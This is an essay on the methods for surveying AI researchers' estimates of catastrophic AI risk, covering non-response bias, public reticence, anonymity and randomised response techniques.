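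Economists often use *selection models* to estimate the opinions of people who never answer. The simplest kind ranks people by how willing they are to respond. Those who answer without payment come first, followed by those who answer only when paid. The analyst then extends the trend in opinion between these two groups to the people who don't answer even when paid.

This gave inaccurate estimates in Norway. About 63% of the unpaid participants had jobs before the lockdown, and the estimate for people who took part only because they were paid was 102%, which is impossible and resulted from random error. Extending the trend in a straight line gave an employment rate of 77% for the whole population, and a standard model from the 1970s gave 83%, but the true rate was 57%. Assuming only that the trend never changed direction gave a range of $5,813 to $8,463 for average monthly earnings, but the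 true average was $3,096.

The trend did change direction, because many of the people at the far end of the line were passive non-respondents, who had weaker ties to work. Dutz and colleagues built a model that uses both payments and reminders to separate the two kinds of non-respondent, and its estimates were closer to the truth. In Norway the models extended a trend from about half of the population to the other half. For ESPAI they would have to extend it from 15% of the list to the remaining 85%, so their estimates would depend even more on the assumed shape of the trend.

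### The 2023 payment pilot

AI Impacts ran a small experiment of this kind for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The organisers put their 20,066 email addresses in random order, then offered the first 1,003 people $50 and the next 1,003 nothing. They sent the invitations on 11 October, and by 15 October the group offered $50 had what Grace and colleagues called a "substantially higher" response rate. The organisers then offered $50 to everyone, including those first offered nothing.

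The organisers ran the pilot to decide whether paying people was worthwhile, and it settled that question. The pilot could also have tested for selection, but AI Impacts has published neither the two groups' response rates nor a comparison of their answers, and nobody else appears to have published a comparison. The anonymised responses are public, so an outsider could compare the groups if the data identify them. They would have to leave out anyone in the unpaid group who answered after the organisers offered them payment too.

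An invented result shows what the comparison could reveal:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 1,000 | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Paid | 1,000 | 150 | 84 (56%) |
| Extra people whom the payment brought in | – | 50 | 24 (48%) |

In this example, researchers who answer for free are more worried than those who answer only for $50. That would support the suspicion that concern motivates people to take part, and suggest that paying everyone had reduced the resulting bias but not necessarily removed it. If those who need $50 were more worried, that would suggest the survey was missing concerned researchers who are too busy to answer for free.

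The pilot was probably too small to tell these cases apart. With 100 and 150 answers, the difference between 60% and 56% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The 48% is even less certain and could be from about 17% to 79%. Finding no significant difference would therefore prove little. Dutz and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier study that used randomised payments and concluded there was little sign of selection. They reanalysed its data and found that, for all but one of the variables, it had too few participants to detect differences that would matter.

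To reduce the 12-point margin to 4 points, the organisers would need about 10,000 people in each group, so they would have to split the entire 2023 list in half. At the response rates in the example, they would get about 500 fewer answers than if they offered everyone payment, and would spend half as much on payments. Losing 500 answers would barely matter, because random error is already a minor problem in a survey this large. It would be harder to reach people who wouldn't respond for $50. AI Impacts lists paying some respondents "much more than $50" as one way it could still measure non-response bias. Offering a third random group several hundred dollars would show whether the answers keep changing as more reluctant researchers take part.

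## Why researchers withhold or shade their estimates in public

Paying reluctant researchers more might persuade them to respond to a survey, but it can't make them answer sincerely. Researchers are more tempted to shade their estimates, up or down, in public, where everyone can see who is speaking.

### Pressures in both directions

Suppose Ines, a researcher at an AI company, tells a journalist that she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Colleagues may laugh at her, and her employer may ask why she is frightening customers. If regulators act on warnings like hers, her shares in the company could lose value. Even after she leaves, a contract may forbid her to criticise the company. She therefore has reasons to give a lower figure or say nothing.

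Other incentives favour a high figure. Journalists are more likely to call someone who predicts disaster, and foundations that pay for work on catastrophic risk are unlikely to fund someone who thinks the risk is negligible. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suggest that claiming a high p(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to signal identity and commitment to the cause. An employee who warns that their company's product could overpower humanity also tells investors that it is extremely powerful.

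The direction in which researchers shade their estimates may depend more on the audience than on the speaker. Suppose three members of a sceptical university department put the risk of catastrophe at 0%, 2% and 10%, and three members of an AI safety group put it at 10%, 25% and 60%. If everyone shades their answer halfway towards their own group's median, the department reports 1%, 2% and 6%, and the safety group reports 17.5%, 25% and 42.5%. The medians stay the same, but the two people who agreed on 10% now seem to disagree by a factor of about three, and each group looks more united than it is.

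### Hansen and the ice sheets

Climate scientists argued about their own reticence long before AI researchers did, and they could compare their forecasts with measurements. James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, began the argument after testifying in a lawsuit between car manufacturers and the state of California that sea level was likely to rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who agreed publicly. He couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with glaciologists.

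Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, blamed scientists' reticence on what he called the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 Mercer had warned that burning fossil fuels could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer's warning alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that scientists who played down the danger won research funding more easily. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and specifically criticised that paper.

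Hansen's best evidence of hidden beliefs is a 1989 article in the journal Science about a climate conference. Participants told the reporter that in a secret ballot, most people there would say greenhouse warming had probably arrived. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things "we are reluctant to say ourselves". These scientists were describing their own silence, whereas on ice sheets Hansen relied on his impression of what colleagues thought and admitted that he couldn't see how to prove they were holding back. That impression is weaker evidence because an outspoken person can easily mistake other people's silence for agreement.

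Hansen's own estimate of sea-level rise shows the danger of correcting for reticence by guesswork. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres this century, leaving out any future speed-up in the flow of the ice sheets. Hansen then supposed that the ice sheets would add one centimetre between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, for a total of about five metres by 2095. He said he couldn't prove the doubling time but was confident it was a better assumption than a steady rate. In a 2008 comment on the blog RealClimate, a scientist objected to presenting such a hypothesis as a supported theory before anyone had tested it. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 for very high emissions, though it couldn't rule out about two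 metres. The 2007 range looks too low, but Hansen's five metres is much further from the later estimate.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), reviewed comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened and found more underestimates than overestimates. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The IPCC's first report, however, projected more warming than occurred. Brysse and colleagues called the tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama". They think it arises mostly because scientists themselves value restraint and distrust emotion, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one.

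Attacks from outside also encourage scientists to hold back. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

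A forecast can be too low and still be sincere, so the sea-level comparison doesn't show that anyone concealed a belief. The IPCC authors who left out faster ice flow in 2007 had no model they trusted for it, and several told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement they could at the time. The interviews contain more direct evidence of concealment. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many IPCC scenarios were worse than the ones in the report. But he was speaking for other people, and Brysse and colleagues present their idea as a hypothesis that needs more work.

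Gavin Schmidt, another climate scientist, thought the case for such a bias was "weak tea". In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), he argued that the examples mostly show scientists preferring things they can calculate. He also pointed to colleagues who had readily made dramatic predictions, such as an imminent loss of Arctic sea ice extrapolated from a curve. He added that the claim that scientists are reticent can't easily be refuted, since reticent scientists won't admit to it, and that this lets people dismiss any expert who doubts their preferred disaster scenario.

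A reader who signed as "stefan" replied to Schmidt that the dramatic forecasters were exceptions, and that scientists who make bold claims risk ridicule, public attacks and their credibility. He added that a report which many authors must agree on tends to settle on the weakest claims they can all accept. Both could be right, since committees may err low while individuals in the same field who seek publicity err high.

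Schmidt also considers whether scientists play down the worst cases because they think frightened people give up, but he finds little evidence that they do. An AI researcher could play down the risk for this reason, or could exaggerate it in the belief that only fear will make governments act.

Reticence among climate scientists makes reticence among AI researchers plausible, but we can't infer from it which way the AI estimates are biased. Fossil fuel companies attacked climate scientists for raising the alarm, whereas AI companies employ many of the researchers in question, and some of their chief executives talk about extinction themselves. The norm of restraint that Brysse and colleagues describe probably applies in university computer science departments, but it may be much weaker at a company founded out of worry about AI.

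### Researchers who have no number to give

Some people who decline to give a probability aren't hiding one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a figure for extinction from AI well enough for governments to act on it. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to an AI takeover has ever happened. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory predicts how technology and governments will develop. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

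Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events, so it gives little reason to trust a forecaster's personal judgement about them. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%, and so wildly overstates one-in-a-million risks. They calculate that, with a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better forecaster coming out ahead. That figure is for two people forecasting different events. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than anyone makes.

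In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus but wrote in a personal capacity, counters that putting probabilities on unique or distant events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. AI Impacts' point that governments already rely on some guess about the future supports this argument, but it doesn't make the guess reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less neutral than their argument about method suggests. They list several reasons why published estimates may be too high, including self-selection into the field, but give no matching list of reasons why estimates may be too low, such as fear of ridicule.

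Some researchers refuse on principle to give an estimate because they don't think a rough guess is worth recording. They have no number to hide, so they aren't being reticent, but their refusal can bias a survey in the same way as a boycott by sceptics. More privacy or money won't get them to answer unless they can be persuaded that a guess is worth giving.

Leading figures differ in how far they refuse to estimate the risk. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he had no p(doom) because a number would imply precision that nobody has. He still called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who founded AMI Labs, calls any guess a wild one but also considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". To compare the two, LeCun evidently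 has some idea of how likely each is. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gives a range of 10% to 20% but says that anyone who offers such figures is reporting a gut feeling.

An outsider can't tell from the wording whether a refusal to give an estimate is principled or convenient. Hassabis's reason is a good one, but an executive hiding an alarming private estimate could also give it. Consistency is some guide, since a person who rejects "10%" as baseless should also reject "practically zero".

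### A statement and a contract

Someone who issues a new public warning about AI may have been hiding the belief, may have just changed their mind, or may have voiced the same opinion for years to a smaller audience. The best-known warnings since 2023 include all three. To show that someone was hiding a belief, we need evidence of what they thought before they spoke publicly.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wrote in its introduction that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to overcome this obstacle and create common knowledge that many experts were worried. A researcher might know that five colleagues share her fears and still keep quiet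 because she thinks each of them believes they are alone. Once all six have signed the same statement, each can see that the others know, and none of them has to be the first to speak.

More than 350 people signed the statement at the start. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that some industry leaders had until then voiced their concerns only in private. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* relayed the newspaper's description of a "coming-out". If Hendrycks was right, those leaders were making public a belief they already held. Hinton, however, signed after changing his mind. Weeks earlier he had told the same newspaper that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had neither hidden his view nor changed it. He had written in 2015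 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the center said it hoped signatures would move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. A single sentence with no probability in it suits that purpose. It also lets someone who puts the risk at 1% sign alongside someone who puts it at 90%, so readers can infer very little about anyone's estimate from the signatures.

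Contracts can discourage researchers from giving their estimates in public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company released former employees from the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, soon told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

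A promise not to criticise OpenAI doesn't clearly prevent anyone from saying "I think the risk is 20%". But a former employee who could lose shares worth a large part of the family's savings would be unwise to risk finding out. The contract therefore affected which former employees the public heard from. Those who spoke could afford to lose the shares or were alarmed enough not to care. The others had a strong reason to stay silent, and nobody knows what the people who did so believed.

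In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, and they asked employers not to enforce promises of silence about risks. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter is good evidence that employees felt unable to speak freely, but it contains no probabilities, so it can't show how far off public estimates were.

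By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). A letter two years earlier had thirteen signatures. The increase might mean that many more employees had become worried, or that worried employees had become less afraid to say so. The later letter also made a different request, which may have been easier to agree with.

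### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the commercial pressure around it, not fake. His post made this view public, but it doesn't reveal how long he had held it. He gave up his job as he spoke, so he no longer had an employer to offend.

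Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, kept his job. He gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade in a reply agreeing with Coxon, and added that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger had been publishing since 2019 on how AI systems could come to pursue goals of their own, so his concern was already public, but the reply reached a larger audience.

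Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the 10% median from the 2022 ESPAI question about humans losing control of AI. That question had no deadline, so the two figures are further apart than they look. A 10% risk in every decade would come to 65% over a century. Hubinger may well expect most of the danger in the next few years, but more than 10% within ten years is still a much stronger claim than 10% at any time.

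Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and said he was speaking only for himself, went further and described what other people believe. He wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is the closest the episode comes to evidence of hidden beliefs, since senior staff rarely publish their estimates. But it is one person's impression, and Coxon had a different one, saying that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Among ESPAI participants, seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome. Marks may be right about the people he works with, but they are not a representative sample of the industry.

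Others reported a change of mind. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote a few hours before Coxon's post that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. If we take him at his word, he had not been withholding an older worry. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) describes Paul Christiano, who had defended the 2023 ESPAI results, as a longstanding believer in the danger, and quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had published detailed estimates in 2023, so his belief was already public, and only the timing seems to have changed.

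Speaking up was less risky for these people than it would have been for many others. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so an employee there who voices fear is agreeing with the company's public position. Hubinger also admitted that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence, which is riskier to say, especially when the company is preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. None of the people quoted here works for a company that treats the subject as nonsense, where employees who spoke up would face a colder reception.

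The public reaction also gave other researchers a reason to hesitate before speaking. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts wanted tighter oversight in response to recorded incidents, not panic. A researcher can fully agree with that and still put the risk at 10%, but may be reluctant to explain to reporters how the two views are compatible.

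In November more employees talked, this time anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may "slow down or hold back" even at a cost, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements.

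The words "no longer" suggest changed beliefs, and Mills writes that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. The sources' anonymity suggests that speaking openly is still risky, but they were also describing secret models, and an employee who leaks confidential information needs anonymity whatever they think about extinction. None of them gave a probability. The article can't show that employees understate their estimates when they speak under their own names, because it doesn't compare named and anonymous answers to the same question.

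### Lists of p(doom) quotations

Newspapers often collect public estimates in a list. The one below combines those of Scribner and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

| Person | Position | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety scientist | 99.99% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director, Center for AI Safety | Over 80% |
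| Elon Musk | Chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | About 20%, or 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto | 10–20% |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Over 0% |
| Yann LeCun | Founder, AMI Labs | None |

The median of the six usable figures is 50%, using the middle of each range. If Altman and LeCun belong at the bottom, the median of all eight is about 19%. Two people who gave no usable number can move the median that much because the list is short and its figures vary widely.

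A longer list would have the same defect, because these lists, unlike ESPAI, have no sampling frame. A name appears only if the person has stated a number publicly and a journalist found it worth printing, and both steps favour extreme estimates. Suppose one researcher in ten puts the risk at 50% or more. If these researchers are four times as likely as their colleagues to state a number in public, and journalists are three times as likely to quote them when they do, this tenth of researchers will make up 57% of the list.

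The entries don't all refer to the same kind of doom either. Scribner gives Amodei's range as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction. In 2023, Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a list could report either number as his p(doom).

Figures also change as people repeat them. Scribner's article describes Hubinger's "greater than 10%" as a "non-zero chance", which could also describe a one-in-a-billion chance. Shendruk quotes him correctly but then changes his timeframe from the next decade to 2030.

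Shendruk thinks the lists of p(doom) estimates mainly reflect promotion. In her view, only the expert's reputation supports a well-known expert's p(doom), and the percentage sign makes a hunch look like a measurement. She also agrees that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, and thinks this distraction benefits the companies that profit from AI.

The commercial version of this argument explains some entries better than others. Musk and Amodei run companies that gain if investors believe AI is enormously powerful. But the three highest figures come from people who don't sell AI models, and Altman, who heads OpenAI and has as much to sell as anyone, is listed with the least informative figure. If large numbers were good advertising, we would expect him to offer one. Hubinger's statement would also be poor advertising, since he told potential investors that his employer had no plan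 for the problem.

Attention and loyalty more plausibly explain the highest figures. Yudkowsky has a book to sell, and Hendrycks runs an organisation that aims to reduce the risk. Both could be sincere, because people who think catastrophe is likely tend to write books about it and start organisations to prevent it. Readers can't tell from a newspaper quotation whether the belief led to the career or the career now rewards the belief.

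## Anonymity and indirect questioning

If researchers change their estimates because other people will see them, hiding who gave which answer should help. Survey organisers can promise privacy or use question formats in which a person's reply doesn't reveal their view. Either method could reduce reticence among AI researchers, but nobody has measured how much reticence there is. Both can also change a survey's results for reasons unrelated to honesty.

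### Who can see the answer

People use the word "anonymous" for several arrangements. Suppose Ines, the hypothetical company researcher, enters 10% in a survey. Her answer is *anonymous* if nobody, including the organisers, can connect it to her. It is *confidential* if the organisers can connect it to her but promise not to tell anyone. Publishing her 10% without her name is *unattributed publication*, which hides her identity from readers even if the organisers know it. Unattributed publication may be enough for someone who fears ridicule, but someone who could lose a job may also worry about a leak or a court order, and only full anonymity protects against those.

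ESPAI is closer to confidential than anonymous. AI Impacts published the 2023 answers without names, but the organisers knew who had taken part and looked up some respondents' backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues were later able to match some participants in the 2016 round to their answers.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, offered participants confidentiality and unattributed quotation. They interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, recorded the conversations and then removed the names. They labelled quotations by participant number and type of job, and let participants check their quotations before publication and choose to be named. The protection wasn't perfect, as the appendix gives one PhD student's university.

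The interviews had no comparable group of named participants, so they can't show whether anyone would have spoken differently under their own name. The interviewers also didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe, but participants did describe where speaking up feels risky. One PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics feared losing funding over such discussions, whereas company leaders encouraged them.

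This suggests that academics may be more reticent than company staff, at least in conversations with colleagues. But academics in the study were also more sceptical of explosive progress, so their low level of public concern may be sincere. The sample is also small and selective. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed, and ten of those came through the team's professional network or other participants' recommendations.

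Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Panellists couldn't see who had given which answer, so they should be less likely to defer to eminent colleagues.

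Saeri and colleagues describe the answers as anonymous and report them only in aggregate. But in later rounds the survey form filled in each person's earlier answers, so the system must have linked answers to respondents. Many panellists are also named as co-authors or in the acknowledgements, which makes their participation public, though their ratings do not appear beside their names.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. These estimates can't show whether privacy made the experts more candid, because nobody answered under their own name for comparison. The study also counted events far short of extinction as catastrophes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Some panellists had volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 invited experts whom the team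 could track, 20% completed the survey, and the team warns that people who volunteer may be unusually worried.

### Candour and carelessness

Research on other sensitive subjects gives good reason to expect some reticence. In *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) reviewed studies of topics such as drug use and abortion, and concluded that misreporting is quite common and depends largely on the situation. Respondents edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble with other people who might find out.

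*Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* summarises another finding from the review, that people disclose more when they fill in a form themselves than when an interviewer asks. ESPAI and most other surveys of AI researchers already have this advantage because participants answer online. Stronger anonymity on an online form may therefore change answers less than the older evidence on interviews suggests.

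People can also skip a sensitive question or abandon the whole survey because of it. In one randomised test described in the same article, asking for a Social Security number lowered the response rate to a postal questionnaire by 3.4 percentage points. Reticence can therefore cause non-response, and a promise of privacy can change who takes part as well as what they say.

Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, ran into this problem. They mailed a questionnaire to 324 male veterans of the 1991 Gulf War who had applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress. It included questions about sexual abuse. The researchers randomly assigned the veterans to three levels of privacy:

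| Privacy | How the researchers tracked replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Identifying code on the questionnaire | 56% |
| Intermediate | Code on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival | 63% |
| Anonymous | Unmarked questionnaire, with a coded postcard sent back separately | 62% |

The differences in response rate were small enough to be due to chance. The share of respondents reporting sexual abuse ranged from 14% to 33% across groups and was highest in the intermediate group. If privacy simply made people more honest, the fully anonymous group should have reported the most.

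Murdoch and colleagues give three reasons why an anonymous survey might produce a higher figure. The same people may answer more honestly. People with a stigmatising experience who would otherwise have stayed away may take part, which makes the sample more representative. Or anonymity may attract so many of them that the sample overrepresents them. All three could happen among AI researchers if worried company employees responded to an invitation's promise of anonymity.

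Anonymity gives people less reason to lie, but it can also make them less careful, because nobody can hold them to account for their answers. In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, Lelkes and colleagues (2012) describe three studies with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led the students to report more unflattering things about themselves, but it consistently made their answers less accurate.

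Careless answers could seriously distort ESPAI's results, because many participants have barely thought about the extinction question. If one anonymous respondent in twenty typed 50% when their considered answer would be 5%, the mean would rise by more than two percentage points. If the anonymous answers were higher than the named ones for this reason, the organisers might mistake the difference for candour.

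### Bensinger's survey

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed people working on long-term risks from AI. He invited about 117 people at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 40%.

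These figures were higher than most estimates that people in the same field had published under their own names. Bensinger had expected something like this because, he argued, people sound like crackpots when they give a high number and like sober scientists when they give a low but worrying one.

Another participant in the online discussion of the results described doing this unintentionally. In two conversations with people likely to be put off by short timelines, the participant gave uncharacteristically low probabilities of transformative AI arriving within ten years, and noticed afterwards. The participant had also felt uneasy about entering 65% in an earlier survey, despite believing it was anonymised, but entered it anyway.

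A commenter then objected that if fear of attribution explained the gap, other anonymous surveys should also have produced high estimates, but three earlier ones had all produced lower estimates than Bensinger's. The closest comparison is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021), which reports an August 2020 survey sent to many of the same organisations. One of its organisers gave the overall risk figures in the discussion.

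| | Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Bensinger, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 75 of 135 | 44 of about 117 |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | Future drastically less valuable because AI didn't do what its deployers intended |
| Answer format | Choice of percentages from 0.0001% to 100% | Any number |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |
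| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |

The 2020 question covered more kinds of catastrophe, which should have made its figures higher. Several other differences would have lowered them. "Drastically less valuable" may sound more likely than "existential catastrophe", even though the organisers meant roughly the same thing. The 2020 form offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

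Bensinger's sample also included more people from MIRI, where pessimism was common. The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer had a mean of 80%. Leaving them out lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%, so they explain only part of the gap. However, 17 people named no employer, and some of them may also have worked at MIRI.

Bensinger's survey was not fully anonymous either. He removed respondents' names before publishing the answers, so he must have been able to see at least some of the names. Many participants would have known that he considered the risk high, and some may have given higher numbers to please him. With only 44 replies, chance could also account for some of the difference.

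The commenter's objection doesn't refute the reticence hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people give lower numbers under their own names than they do privately, and comparing two private surveys doesn't test that. But the 2020 results do show that the median can triple between two private surveys of similar people, so the gap between Bensinger's results and the published estimates is poor evidence of reticence.

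### A randomised comparison

Organisers could measure the effect of attribution by varying only the privacy terms. They would send every researcher the same invitation, then randomly assign the terms on the page just before the extinction question. Some participants would read that the organisers planned to publish their answers beside their names. Others would be promised confidentiality, and the rest would get a form that stored no identifying information. Any payment would need a separate form, like the veterans' postcards.

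Assigning the terms this late means that they can't affect who starts the survey. They can still affect who skips the question, as in this invented result:

| Privacy terms | Reached the question | Answered it | Gave at least a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 1,000 | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| Confidential | 1,000 | 950 | 361 (38%) |
| Anonymous | 1,000 | 960 | 384 (40%) |

The ten-point gap between the named and anonymous groups has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But 160 more people skipped the question in the named group than in the anonymous group. Skipping could explain the whole gap only if 144 of them, or nine in ten, would have given an estimate of at least 10%. It's more likely that some people skipped and others lowered their number. Either way, attribution would have made the published figure too low.

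A method from the veterans' study would help show which groups of researchers did not respond. Murdoch and colleagues printed a short code on each questionnaire, disguised as part of the return address, that recorded facts such as the veteran's age group and branch of service. Each code could apply to very many people, so it identified nobody, but it let the researchers compare respondents with non-respondents even in the anonymous group. Organisers of AI surveys could use a code for "industry, North America, senior" in the same way, and could tell participants about it. They should also count explicit refusals separately, as Perneger, Cullati and colleagues (2014) did in *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias*, an experiment with hospital doctors and nurses.

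To detect carelessness, the survey should include a few factual questions with known answers and some opinion questions that nobody finds embarrassing. If anonymous participants got more facts wrong, or if their answers to the harmless questions also varied more, their higher risk estimates would be weaker evidence of candour.

The organisers would also need to compare groups within each type of workplace. If sceptical departments lower public estimates and safety organisations raise them, the overall average could hide both effects.

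Such an experiment needs roughly as many participants as ESPAI already gets. With 1,000 people per group, it could fairly reliably detect a difference of five or six percentage points. Splitting Bensinger's 44 respondents into two groups would have given a margin of error of about 30 points on the difference between them.

### Randomised response

Some people won't trust even a sincere promise of anonymity. *Randomised response*, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects them by making each answer depend partly on chance.

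Suppose Ines spins a virtual wheel that only she can see. It selects the sensitive statement, "I put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more", with probability 0.75, and the opposite statement, "I put the risk below 10%", with probability 0.25. She replies "true" or "false" without revealing which statement she got. A "true" could mean that she puts the risk at 10% or more and got the sensitive statement, or that she puts it below 10% and got the opposite one.

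The organisers can't interpret any single reply, but they know how the wheel behaves. Let $\pi$ be the share of respondents who hold the sensitive view and $p$ the probability of getting the sensitive statement. The share who reply "true" should be

$$\lambda = p\,\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi).$$

Rearranging gives Warner's estimate of the share who hold the view:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\hat{\lambda} + p - 1}{2p - 1}.$$

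If 40% of respondents hold the view, the expected share of "true" replies is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 45%. Putting 0.45 into the second formula gives (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.5, which is 40%.

The protection is only partial. Before Ines replies, an outsider who knows the overall figures would put the chance that she holds the view at 40%. A reply of "true" raises this to 67%, and a reply of "false" lowers it to 18%. Setting $p$ closer to one half would protect her better, but at exactly one half the replies would contain no information about anyone.

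The randomness makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

$$\frac{1}{|2p-1|}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 respondents, this comes to about 3.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 for asking the same people directly. The indirect method would need about 4,100 respondents to match that, more than any ESPAI round has had.

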